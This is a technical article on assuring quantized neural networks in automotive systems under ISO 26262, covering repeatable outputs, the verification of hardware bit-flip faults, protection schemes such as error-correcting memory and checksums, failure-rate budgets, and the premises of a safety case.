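ISO 26262 does not require a neural network to return identical bits on every run. Part 8 requires configuration management, which lets engineers identify a work product and reproduce it later under the same conditions. Part 6 lists back-to-back comparison of a model and its code among its test methods, and Part 5 describes comparing redundant channels as a way to detect hardware faults. Engineers infer that they need repeatable outputs to meet provisions like these, but a justified tolerance could also satisfy these provisions.

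Repeatability makes faults easier to find and diagnose. If a fault appears once in a thousand runs, a thousand repeats have a 37% chance of missing it. An engineer investigating an incident also needs to replay the recorded camera frames and get the output that the car acted on. If outputs vary between runs, it is hard to tell a hardware fault from a change in the order of addition. Shanmugavelu and colleagues add that this variation can hide real errors in tests that use a tolerance, and can prevent certification of commercial products.

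Redundant channels need repeatable results most directly, because two chips run the same network on the same frame and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs disagree. If harmless variation causes false alarms, engineers have to loosen the comparison, which makes it less sensitive to faults. Agreement doesn't show that the output is correct, however, because two copies of one engine share any compiler error.

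### Exact comparison or a tolerance

Suppose two channels run the integer version of the example neuron, but one still has the previous release's bias of 0.085 instead of 0.1. At the input (148, 107), the correct channel returns 112, a score of 0.2635, and the other returns 106, a score of 0.2494. The rival's score of 0.25 lies between them, so only the correct channel detects the pedestrian. A comparator with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept the difference of 0.014, while an exact comparison would report it immediately.

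Exact comparison works for integer layers on any chips that follow the same reference definition. It also works for floating-point layers if both channels run the same repeatable engine on the same chip model, with identical inputs and batches. When exact comparison works, the channels can exchange short checksums instead of whole outputs. If the channels use different chips or kernels, floating-point layers must be compared within a tolerance.

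*TAO* compares ways of choosing a tolerance for differences between runs. It checks outside computing providers' results against a second run, one operator at a time. One tolerance is the worst-case rounding bound for any order of addition. Another assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero, so they partly cancel. For a sum of 1,000 terms in FP32, this assumption lowers the limit from about 0.006% to 0.00075% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, with at least 99.93% confidence.

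The third tolerance comes from measurements. For each operator, the researchers compared outputs from four GPU models on 50 inputs, recorded the largest difference at each percentile, and multiplied it by three. For two language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the measured differences and the bounds were both often around 10^−5.

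The researchers tested each tolerance by trying to change the network's answer with small errors added throughout the network, each within the limit. The table shows how often they succeeded when the target was one of the classes or words that scored just below the original answer.

| Network | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Measured limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
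| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

No attack on the image classifier succeeded, but under the worst-case bound the attempts still closed 34% of the gap to the target class on average, compared with 4% under the measured differences before tripling. These figures show that a mathematically sound rounding bound can be too loose for fault detection. They don't measure how often hardware faults would be missed, because a fault rarely produces thousands of coordinated errors.

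Measured limits caused no false alarms in 1,000 normal runs per network, but they aren't proved. A new kernel or driver can produce results that exceed them without any fault, so engineers have to measure again after each change. For a vehicle, it makes sense to use the proved bound in the safety proof and a tighter measured limit in the comparator.

### Fixing, recording and retesting an engine

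An engineer can combine these measures as follows:

1. Remove arbitrary choices from the whole pipeline. This includes random layers, repeated scatter positions, atomic additions in custom layers, and sorts without a tie rule.
2. Fix the input sizes, batch size and number formats. Prove that the integer accumulators cannot overflow or clamp partway through a sum.
3. Turn on the determinism settings of any training framework that supplies reference outputs. *TAO* fixes the random seeds, selects repeatable library functions, and disables fast approximations, TF32 and the timing of alternative kernels. On Qwen3-8B, these settings increased running time by only 0.3%.
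4. Build the engine with an editable timing cache. Add the cache, the build logs, and the driver and operating system versions to the build record that accompanies the reference definition.
5. Store a cryptographic hash of the engine file and release that exact file. Rebuilding it for production would create a new engine to test.
6. Run a fixed set of recorded inputs many times on several vehicle computers, after cold starts and with the usual other programs running. Compare every output bit. If 10,000 independent runs show no difference, the rate under those conditions is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.
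7. After any change to the engine, chip or software, repeat these tests and compare the outputs with the stored ones. Integer outputs should match exactly, and floating-point outputs should stay within the proved bound.

If a floating-point output changes after a rebuild, the engineer also has to check that the robustness proof covers the new order of addition, for the reasons Szász and colleagues gave.

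## Analysing the effect of hardware bit flips on the verified network

Every proof so far assumes that the chip reads the weights in the build and executes the operations in the reference definition. If a stored bit flips after release, the vehicle runs a different network, which a proof about the original weights does not cover. In the example neuron, the weight 127 is 01111111 in binary. At the integer input (153, 102), flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 126 and the output from 119 to 118. Flipping the top bit, which holds the sign, changes the weight to −1 and the output to 0, so the neuron misses the pedestrian.

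### What flips bits

Radiation can flip bits even at ground level, where neutrons from cosmic rays occasionally strike a chip. A single-event upset is a flip in a memory cell or register, and rewriting the value repairs it. A single-event transient is a short pulse in the logic, which matters if a register stores it. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a neutron-beam test of a small neural processor, analyzes only upsets, because transients are hard to isolate and mostly end up as flipped bits.

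Ageing can leave a wire permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads rows of memory so often that cells in the neighboring rows lose their charge. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also lists attacks that use lasers, clock glitches and changes in supply voltage.

| Location | Typical causes | How long the error lasts |
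|---|---|---|
| Stored weight or bias | Radiation, Rowhammer | Every frame until the program reloads the value |
| Value passed between layers | Radiation, voltage dips, electrical noise | Usually one frame |
| Accumulator | Radiation | One or a few outputs in one frame |
| Control logic | Radiation, ageing | From one wrong layer to a hang that needs a restart |
| Any worn-out circuit | Ageing | Every time the program uses the circuit |

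An analysis needs a fault model that states which errors to consider, where they occur and how many can occur at once. The simplest fault model allows one flipped bit in one stored weight. The next table applies this model to the example neuron. The lowest outputs are for the square around (0.6, 0.4), where the output must be at least 107.

| Flipped bit | 127 becomes | Output at (153, 102) | Lowest in square | −76 becomes | Output at (153, 102) | Lowest in square |
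|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 205 | 199 |
| 6 | 63 | 55 | 50 | −12 | 162 | 157 |
| 5 | 95 | 87 | 81 | −108 | 98 | 90 |
| 4 | 111 | 103 | 97 | −92 | 108 | 101 |
| 3 | 119 | 111 | 105 | −68 | 124 | 118 |
| 2 | 123 | 115 | 109 | −80 | 116 | 110 |
| 1 | 125 | 117 | 111 | −74 | 120 | 114 |
| 0 | 126 | 118 | 112 | −75 | 120 | 113 |

Seven of the 16 flips cause the network to violate the requirement somewhere in the square. Two of those (bit 3 of the first weight and bit 4 of the second) cause no violation at (153, 102), so testing each fault only at that input would miss them.

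Flipping a higher bit is sometimes less dangerous than flipping a lower one. Flipping the sign bit of −76 raises the score, which is safe for this requirement, though it could cause false detections elsewhere. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites earlier measurements on quantized networks in which flipping a higher bit often did less damage than flipping a lower one. The choice of bits still matters a great deal. *AFarePart* (2025), a tool for dividing networks between accelerators, concentrates its simulated faults on the lowest bits of the weights. In the example, flips in the lowest three bits never violate the requirement.

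### All inputs and all faults

Let D be the input region, F the set of faults in the fault model, and N_f the network after fault f. The statement to prove is:

for every x in D and every f in F, N_f(x) satisfies the requirement

For the example neuron, F contains 48 single-bit faults, eight in each weight and 32 in the bias. A program can check all 48 at all 121 inputs, which is 5,808 cases. Besides the seven weight flips, three flips in the bias (bits 11, 12 and 31) violate the requirement.

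Larger networks have too many faults for this. If F allows up to n flipped bits in each of m parameters, a network with K parameters of Q bits has up to

C(K, m) · (C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n))^m

faults, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An 8-bit network with 109,700 parameters has 877,600 single-bit faults. With one flip in each of two parameters, it has about 385 billion.

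Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, like ordinary verification of a quantized network. It would be harder if the weights could take any real value in a range, because an unknown weight would then multiply an unknown input. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify. The difficulty doesn't arise with memory faults because they can change a stored weight to only finitely many values.

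### How BFAVerifier works

BFAVerifier, the tool by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, checks one parameter at a time:

1. List every value the parameter can take after up to n flips, and enclose these values in one negative and one nonnegative range.
2. Propagate bounds through the network with the parameter anywhere in one of these ranges. The bounds extend those of DeepPoly to cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs.
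3. If the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, halve the range and try again, down to single values if necessary.
4. Collect the parameters that remain undecided and encode them in a mixed-integer linear program. Each possible altered value gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1.

The tool separates negative from nonnegative values because the bounds are looser when a range includes both signs. In the example, single flips turn 127 into −1 or into a value between 63 and 126. The range from 63 to 126 gives a lowest output of 50, which proves nothing about most of those values. Halving the range eventually isolates 63, which still fails, so the tool runs the exact step and finds a real counterexample. If the fault model covered only the lowest three bits, the range from 123 to 126 would give a lowest output of 109 and prove all three cases in one calculation.

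Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured how much time the ranges save on a sample of parameters from 28 MNIST networks, the largest with about six million parameters. For the 8-bit networks, running DeepPoly separately for every fault took about 488 GPU-hours, while using the ranges took 15. Both methods proved almost exactly the same parameters safe.

The complete method has to cover every parameter, and its published results cover only much smaller networks. The next table combines results for two MNIST networks, one with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one with five. Each row covers 120 problems, one for each combination of network, image (20 per network) and maximum number of bit flips in one parameter (one, two or four).

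| Bits | Input radius | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 118 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 76 | 5 | 39 |
| 8 | 0 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 65 | 6 | 49 |

The range analysis took about 12 minutes per problem at radius 0 and 34 minutes at the larger radii with reported times. The exact step had a one-hour limit on 30 processor threads.

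The results were much worse on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Of 165 problems whose requirement held without faults, BFAVerifier proved 14, refuted 133 and ran out of time on 18. Yet for every requirement, the range analysis had proved an average of at least 98% of the parameters safe. A single vulnerable parameter refutes the requirement, and a network with thousands of parameters can easily contain one.

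Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist bit flips better, but their results are mixed. In an 8-bit network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, each of the 20 test images had at least one single-bit flip that changed its predicted class. With 30 neurons per layer, none of the images did. An engineer therefore has to analyse the exact network in the build.

BFAVerifier's model differs from an integer network in a vehicle. It stores weights and biases as integers but dequantizes them before calculating, so it has no integer accumulator or requantization. Its biases have 4 or 8 bits, whereas a vehicle chip often uses 32. An engineer could in principle add the binary variables from step 4 to an integer program that models rounding and clamping, but the integer verifiers described earlier keep the weights fixed. BFAVerifier also alters only one parameter at a time, so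 its proofs do not cover a burst that flips bits in two neighboring weights.

### Activations, accumulators and control logic

A verifier can analyze a flip in a value passed between layers in much the same way, by letting that value range over everything the flip could produce and propagating bounds through the remaining layers. The altered value depends on the input, so the simplest sound range for an 8-bit value is 0 to 255. A fault inside the accelerator is harder to model because one register may be used for many neurons in turn.

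At (153, 102), the example neuron's finished accumulator holds 18156. Flipping any single one of its lowest seven bits leaves the output at 119, because requantization discards the difference. Flipping only bit 14 lowers the output to 12, and flipping only bit 31 lowers it to 0. The other 23 single-bit flips change the output but keep it above 107, and 16 of them raise it to 255.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, found a similar pattern by simulating an 8-bit accelerator at the level of individual registers. They flipped a random register bit at a random moment and compared the result with a fault-free run. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the class. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed it, at worst, about 25% of the time for a simple three-layer MNIST network, 2.5% for a convolutional MNIST network, and 30% for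 a similar convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The accumulator is vulnerable because its high bits represent large numbers and it holds a value for many cycles. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference between the two convolutional networks to accuracy (98.6% on MNIST but 70.8% on CIFAR-10), since a less certain network has smaller margins.

None of these methods provides a comparable formal result for control logic, and the evidence comes from fault-injection experiments. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-center GPU, using more than three million simulator hours. About half of the corrupted output values were zeros, mostly because faults in control logic prevented calculations. Such faults often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. Among the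 values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flip, and the errors recurred at regular spacings in memory. A fault model with one flip in one value does not describe these faults, so a proof based on it provides little assurance about a worn-out chip.

Such an error can escape system monitoring. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes an accelerator that repeatedly classified ten CIFAR-10 images in a proton beam. In one event, it assigned 39 consecutive inputs to a class that none of the ten images belonged to. The program kept running at its normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. At 30 frames per second, 39 wrong frames would last 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 meters per second travels 39 meters.

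That test used a narrow beam aimed at the chip and a wide beam that also hit the external memory and other circuits on the board. All nine failures began under the wide beam, so protecting only the accelerator might not have prevented them. Beam tests include real physical effects that simulations leave out, but researchers can rarely tell from them which register failed, so Jonckers and colleagues used simulation.

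Fault injection also involves a trade-off between realism and speed. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024) notes that methods based on a hardware description give realistic results but take prohibitively long for neural networks. Altering the program's instructions is faster, but it requires assuming how a hardware fault appears to software.

### What each protection guarantees

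Error-correcting memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, chosen so that any two valid words differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid word, so the decoder can restore it. After two flips, the decoder can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips can look like a single flip in a different valid word, so the decoder may restore the wrong word. If no word collects more than one flip before the memory corrects it, the network always receives its original weights, and the existing proof still applies.

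In a neutron test of a 28-nanometer chip, *Trikarenos* (2024) recorded 18,786 memory errors, all of them single-bit, and the memory corrected every one. Error correction helped less in Ma and Bloom's simulation, where a third of particle strikes flipped several neighboring bits. For six small regression networks, the error-correcting code lengthened the time between reloads of clean weights by a median factor of 1.62 if a 5% rise in the networks' error was acceptable, and by only 1.07 if a 50% rise was acceptable.

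The memory layout probably explains much of the difference. Chip designers often place the bits of one word far apart, so that a burst flips one bit in each of several words. The simulation flips consecutive bits of the stored weights, so several flips fall in the same word. An engineer needs the layout of the actual chip to know which result is closer to its behaviour.

**Duplication and triplication.** If at most one copy of a calculation fails, comparing two copies detects every wrong output, and a majority vote among three corrects it. This guarantee holds for any network and any fault within one copy, including faults in control logic. It does not cover faults in a shared input, a shared copy of the weights or the voter. Duplication needs roughly twice the hardware, and triplication roughly three times. Kushner and colleagues propose triplicating only the most significant digits, but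 their hardware is still in progress. Verification could help choose which bits to protect. In the example neuron, protecting the ten dangerous bits out of 48 would be enough to meet the requirement in the square, though other regions would add more bits.

**Checksums on matrix products.** A checksum can detect errors in a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a layer contains the example neuron and another with weights 40 and 20. Adding their weights in advance gives a checksum row of 167 and −56. At (153, 102), the neurons' sums without biases are 11679 and 8160, which total 19839. The checksum row gives the same total, 167 × 153 − 56 × 102 = 19839. If a bit flip then changes the weight 127 to 126, the first sum falls to 11526, and the error shows up as a difference of 153 between the two totals.

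In integer arithmetic the two totals agree exactly, so the check detects any single wrong sum and never raises a false alarm, but it can miss two errors that cancel. The checksum row also has to be computed at build time, because recomputing it from the altered weights would change both totals equally. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a second checksum that multiplies each sum by its position. If the row has only one error, dividing the difference in the second checksum by the difference in the first gives the error's position. Neither checksum covers the requantization that follows.

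Floating-point checksums are much weaker because rounding makes the two totals differ even on healthy hardware. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured about 80 million of these differences in BF16 and set a threshold that allows one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. At that threshold, the check detected 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. At 50 multiplications per frame and 30 frames per second, this rate produces a false alarm about every 11 minutes.

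An undetected error could in principle be added to the error bound E, since a single error that passes the check cannot be much larger than the threshold. But for Khosla's matrices, the threshold corresponds to an error of about 13 in one value, which is far too loose for a useful proof when typical correct values have a magnitude of around 21. Some versions of the check deliberately let small errors pass because networks often tolerate them. *ReaLM* (2025) uses injection experiments to choose when to intervene, so its protection is statistical.

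Clamping each activation to its known range prevents a flipped exponent bit from turning a small number into an enormous one. In FP32, one flip can change 0.078125 to 1.25 × 2^124. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) bases a safety case on supervising activation ranges. If a verifier has proved the range for every permitted input, clamping never changes a correct value, and a fault can move a value by at most the width of the range. Ranges measured on test data give neither guarantee for new inputs.

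Clamping adds less to an integer network, which already clamps every stored value. The example neuron's outputs span the full 0 to 255 over all inputs, so clamping to a range proved for all inputs would have no effect. The tighter range of 112 to 126 holds only for inputs inside the square, and the vehicle cannot determine which square the correct input belongs to. Ma and Bloom add that clamping can harm regression networks, because their outputs depend on the exact size of internal values.

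### From raw failures to the ASIL D target

Part 5 of ISO 26262 asks how often random hardware faults could violate a safety goal. ISO published the edition in force in 2018 and opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next one on October 14, 2026. Failure rates are usually in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Three metrics matter here:

- **Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF).** This is the average rate at which faults violate the safety goal. The targets in In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* are below 10 FIT for ASIL D and below 100 FIT for ASIL C.
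- **Single-point fault metric.** This is the share of the safety-related failure rate that cannot violate the goal through one undetected fault. The ASIL D target is at least 99%.
- **Latent fault metric.** This covers faults that stay hidden until another fault occurs, such as a broken error-correction circuit. According to Renesas, a chip maker, ASIL D requires detecting more than 90% of them.

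*Trikarenos* reports an effective target area of 1.08 × 10^−14 square centimeters for each memory bit. Multiplying this by 13 neutrons per square centimeter per hour, a common reference value for sea level, gives a rough raw rate of 0.00014 FIT per bit. For 4 MiB of weights, that is about 4,700 FIT, or one flip per vehicle every 24 years of continuous operation.

The following calculation is illustrative. Apart from the memory's raw rate, every number is an assumption.

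| Step | Weight memory | Datapath and control logic |
|---|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | 4,700 FIT | 100 FIT |
| Share that would change an output dangerously | 5% | 30% |
| Dangerous rate before protection | 235 FIT | 30 FIT |
| Share detected or corrected in time | 99% | 90% |
| Residual rate | 2.4 FIT | 3.0 FIT |

The total is 5.4 FIT, below the target of 10 FIT. Without error correction in the memory, it would be 238 FIT. The target covers everything that contributes to the safety goal, including sensors, power supplies and other processors. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 FIT of the budget, which would leave 7 FIT for all other components.

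The single-point fault metric is 99.9% for the whole table but 97% for the datapath and control logic alone, which is below the ASIL D target. The large, well-protected memory raises the overall figure. A chip can also have a low PMHF without good fault detection. Texas Instruments (2021) lists a raw rate of 19.31 FIT and a PMHF of 3.67 FIT for a small automotive communication chip. Its single-point fault metric is only 80.75%, so the low PMHF comes more from the low raw rate than from good detection.

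### Which evidence supports which number

Beam tests, field data and standard reliability models supply the raw rate. No analysis of the network can replace them.

Proof and injection give different information about the share of faults that change an output. A proof shows that certain faults never violate the requirement for any input in a region, so they contribute exactly zero to that share there. It does not show how often the remaining faults cause harm, or how much of the vehicle's driving falls inside the region. Injection estimates how often faults cause harm over the inputs in the experiment, but it can miss rare harmful combinations of fault and input. Flipping bit 3 of the example's weight 127 violates the requirement at only 8 of the 121 inputs in the square, so an experiment that tries this fault at one random input from the square has a 93% chance of missing the violation.

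The ACAS Xu results show why an engineer should not confuse a low random failure rate with proof that no single bit flip can violate the requirement. Most parameters are safe, so a random flip will probably hit a safe one, and a rate calculation can take this into account. In most of the tests, however, a single flip could still violate the requirement. An attacker can search for the vulnerable bit, so the random failure rate does not measure the risk from a deliberate attack.

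Proof works well for establishing what share of faults error-correcting codes, voters and integer checksums detect, as long as the faults stay within the fault model. For floating-point thresholds and software monitors, engineers need to measure that share by injecting faults. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that the share often decides whether a chip meets its ASIL, and that injecting every possible fault is impractical for a complex automotive chip. Engineers therefore inject only a sample, which reduces confidence in the measured share, according to *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019).

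If a protection detects all of 299 randomly chosen dangerous faults, the engineer can claim at least 99% detection with 95% confidence. Claiming 99.9% with the same confidence requires about 3,000 faults without a miss. Both claims hold only if the sample has the same mix of faults as the real hardware. Testing with single bit flips in stored weights would not support the 90% detection rate assumed for control logic, where one fault can set thousands of outputs to zero.

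## Assembling the argument from proof to vehicle

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the case's main claim identify the system and model versions, the operating conditions and the acceptance criteria. It also warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces share a weakness or apply under different conditions. For a deployed network, the case has to combine proofs, tests and failure rates that different people produced with different tools.

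### The five premises

Let Q be the set of integer inputs the requirement covers and S the set of acceptable outputs. For an input q, N(q) is the output of the reference definition, C(q) is the output of the compiled program on a healthy chip, and V(q) is the vehicle's actual output on one run. The argument needs five premises:

1. Every situation the requirement covers gives an input in Q, and every output in S satisfies the requirement.
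2. For every q in Q, N(q) is in S.
3. For every q in Q, C(q) = N(q).
4. On every run without a hardware fault, V(q) = C(q), and the output arrives on time.
5. Undetected dangerous hardware faults occur no more often than the target rate.

On a fault-free run, V(q) = C(q) = N(q), which is in S, so the vehicle's output meets the requirement. The fifth premise limits how often a fault can invalidate this argument. For floating-point layers, error bounds replace the equalities, and the proof in premise 2 needs a margin large enough to cover those bounds.

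Premise 3 only has to hold inside Q. For example, a program that rescales with the 8-bit multiplier gives the wrong output for the example neuron at (255, 1), but it agrees with the reference definition at all 121 inputs in the square around (0.6, 0.4), so the argument for the square still works. Checking agreement only outside Q is more dangerous. If the proof covers regions around night images and the chip comparison used only daytime frames, premises 2 and 3 concern different inputs and don't combine.

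| Premise | Acceptable evidence | Assumption left over | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs and outputs | Quantized endpoints of every range, including sensor error | The physical ranges are right | A permitted situation produces a logged input outside Q |
| 2. Integer network | Direct proof, or a real-valued proof with a margin above 2E | The verifier and its encoding are correct | The reference definition violates the requirement at some input in Q |
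| 3. Compiled program | A test of every input, or translation validation of every stage | The reference or formal model describes the chip's arithmetic | One differing bit in an integer output |
| 4. Every run | A fixed engine with no arbitrary choices, repeated runs, and a time limit | Other software doesn't disturb the network | One stored frame gives two outputs, or an output is late |
| 5. Hardware faults | Measured raw rates, plus proof or fault injection | The fault model resembles the real faults | Corrected memory errors or comparator alarms exceed the predicted rate |

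Safety engineers can fit these premises into existing argument templates. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes one set, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which covers the whole development of a machine-learning component.

### A battery estimator, where nearly every link is provable

A battery's state of charge is the charge it holds as a percentage of its capacity. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) closely links underestimation to the most severe hazard it considers, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

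Suppose a small dense network reads a cell's voltage, current and temperature as 8-bit integers and returns an estimate of the state of charge, also as an 8-bit integer. The voltage input covers 2.5 to 4.2 volts. The network must never return an estimate below 80% for a resting cell at 4.1 volts or more.

For premise 1, 4.1 volts corresponds to the integer 240. If the sensor can read 5 millivolts low, the voltage range has to start at 239. An estimate of 80% corresponds to 204. The current must be within one step of zero and the temperature can take any value, so Q contains 17 × 3 × 256 = 13,056 inputs.

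A program can check premise 2 by trying every case. Premise 3 is almost as easy to check, because the network has only 16.8 million possible inputs. *A Lightweight Transfer Learning-Based State-of-Health Monitoring with Application to Lithium-ion Batteries* (2025) measured 1.16 milliseconds per inference for a battery network with about nine hidden nodes on an embedded processor. At that speed, the vehicle's controller could run every input in 5.4 hours. Checking those outputs against the requirement would establish premises 2 and 3 together, so nobody has to trust a verifier or a compiler.

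Aviation researchers have already used sweeps of this size. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran small collision-avoidance networks on every point of a grid, up to about four million points per network. The networks gave the correct advisory at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. A lookup table supplies the correct advisory at the remaining points. The guarantee applies only at grid points, so the system first rounds each continuous measurement to the nearest one. An integer network has no inputs between grid points, but premise 1 must still account for how the measurement is rounded.

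Finer inputs soon make a sweep on the controller impractical. With 12 bits per input, a desktop computer testing a million combinations per second could still try all 69 billion in 19 hours, but the controller would need two and a half years. In that case, an engineer would verify the reference definition on the desktop and use CompCert, or another separately checked compilation, for premise 3.

Premise 4 follows largely from the program's structure. Integer C code with fixed loops, running on one core, has no batches, kernel choices or floating-point sums that could vary. The engineer still needs a worst-case execution time and evidence that other software can't overwrite the network's memory.

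For premise 5, the nine-node network occupies 3.66 KB, or about 30,000 bits. At a million runs per second, a program could flip each bit and rerun the 13,056 inputs after each flip in less than seven minutes. At the raw memory failure rate used earlier, those bits contribute about 4 FIT before any protection, so the processor's logic is the main part that still needs measured failure rates and fault injection.

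A truthful claim for this network could read as follows, with an illustrative failure rate:

> For build 12 on chip revision B, every input that represents a resting cell at 4.1 volts or more gives an estimate of at least 80%, unless a hardware fault alters the calculation. We estimate that undetected faults of this kind occur at no more than 1 FIT.

This doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The true charge also depends on the cell's history and age, so no table of voltage, current and temperature can give the right answer for every input. Skoglund and colleagues therefore add a conventional monitor that can block the estimate based on voltage and temperature. They point out that if the monitor can't intervene in every failure mode, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. They also write that formal methods can't determine whether an AI model meets its safety requirements,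 which is too pessimistic for a network this small.

Many battery estimators are harder to verify. The model that Skoglund and colleagues tested is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier measurements. It reads 300 time steps for each estimate, far too many inputs for a sweep. Valot and colleagues found no suitable code generator that supported the LSTM operator, so they modeled their network by hand in another tool. *Dynamic Loss Balancing for Joint SOH and RUL Prediction of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) proposes a battery network with 8-bit weights and an FP16 softmax for automotive microcontrollers. Even standard integer operators can involve floating point. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports verifying 8-bit ACAS Xu networks with Airbus, but notes that their quantized operators still partly rely on it. Each floating-point step needs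 an error bound, so the argument cannot rely on exact equality throughout.

### A camera network from a closed compiler

The second case uses the stop-sign detector in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, the British standards body. The detector uses YOLO, a popular family of detection networks, and must find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames within 80 meters. Suppose a closed vendor compiler builds the engine for an accelerator.

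Premise 1 is manageable if the requirement refers to raw pixels, though resizing makes the region larger than necessary. Premise 2 probably cannot be proved for the whole detector. Verifiers have proved local robustness for smaller image networks, but the integer methods described earlier time out on networks far smaller than a full-size YOLO detector. An engineer could instead prove robustness in perhaps 500 listed image regions for a small classifier that labels the sign inside each detected box. The engineer would still need to estimate the detector's overall success rate from test images.

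The evidence for premise 3 comes from comparing the release binary with the reference definition, since the customer can't see the compiler's intermediate programs. The evidence for premise 4 comes from repeated runs and the vendor's description of which layers are repeatable. For premise 5, the vendor supplies failure rates and a safety manual, and fault injection provides some of the remaining evidence.

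The tests can't rule out occasional errors. At 30 frames per second, the earlier limit of three mismatches per million frames still allows one wrong frame about every three hours. The 0.03% limit from 10,000 repeated runs allows one deviating frame about every two minutes. The real rates may well be zero. But even these limits hold only if future frames resemble the tested ones, which isn't true of new weather, a new country or an attacker's image.

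The battery claim covers every input in Q. The camera claim covers a stated sample and gives a statistical limit for similar inputs. Even for the 500 regions with a proof, the words "for every input" apply only to the reference definition, because the compiler could have introduced an error at an untested point. A truthful version would be:

> We proved that the reference definition of the sign classifier is robust in the 500 listed image regions. Build 31 matched the reference definition on one million frames drawn at random from the listed test drives. With 95% confidence, fewer than three in a million frames drawn the same way would differ. We have not proved that the compiler preserved the network's function on other frames.

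Shortening the claim to "formally verified camera network" would be misleading, even though real evidence supports every part of the full statement. The full statement should also list the chip, the software versions and the changes that would invalidate it.

If some layers use floating point, "matched" has to mean "stayed within the stated tolerance".

### Where the BSI use case divides the work

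Hawkins addresses errors that arise because the trained network isn't good enough. He assumes that engineers handle random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform separately. This is a reasonable way to keep an example short, and he says the example doesn't address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. But if two real teams divided their work this way, they would leave a gap.

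Quantization can change a network's outputs even when the tools work as designed, so the change isn't a platform fault. The AI team could test the trained network and find it acceptable, and the platform team could confirm that the chip executes the compiled program correctly, without either team checking that the compiled network still meets the AI team's requirement. The same can happen when a compiler legitimately moves a layer to FP16 or changes the order of a sum.

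Hawkins requires the detector to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and box accuracy. In the published results, the chosen model meets this requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. There may be little margin left near that limit, so a small loss from quantization could make the detector fail in haze that the safety case says it can handle. Hawkins doesn't describe a quantized or compiled version, so we can't tell from this example whether that would happen.

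ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the problem. One of the design requirements Hawkins lists is to identify the differences between the development and target environments and evaluate their effect on safety, but the example never applies it. Skoglund and colleagues describe a similar boundary, with AI models under ISO/PAS 8800 and conventional preprocessing under ISO 26262, but a compiled engine can contain both the model and the preprocessing.

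To close the gap, one person should be responsible for premise 3. The AI team would provide the reference definition and the largest deviation its requirements allow. The platform team would return the release binary, its stored integers and the comparison results. The AI team would then repeat its precision and haze tests on that binary.

### What to redo after a change

| Change | What can stay | What to redo |
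|---|---|---|
| New weights | Input ranges and raw failure rates | All proofs, error bounds and overflow checks; comparisons on the chip; the share of bit flips that are dangerous |
| New scales, same trained weights | The real-valued proof | Input ranges if the input scale changed; E or the direct proof; overflow checks; comparisons on the chip; the share of dangerous bit flips |
| Compiler or runtime update | Proofs about the integer network, if its integers and rounding rules are unchanged | Comparisons, repeatability and timing tests; the tool confidence level; error bounds for changed floating-point kernels |
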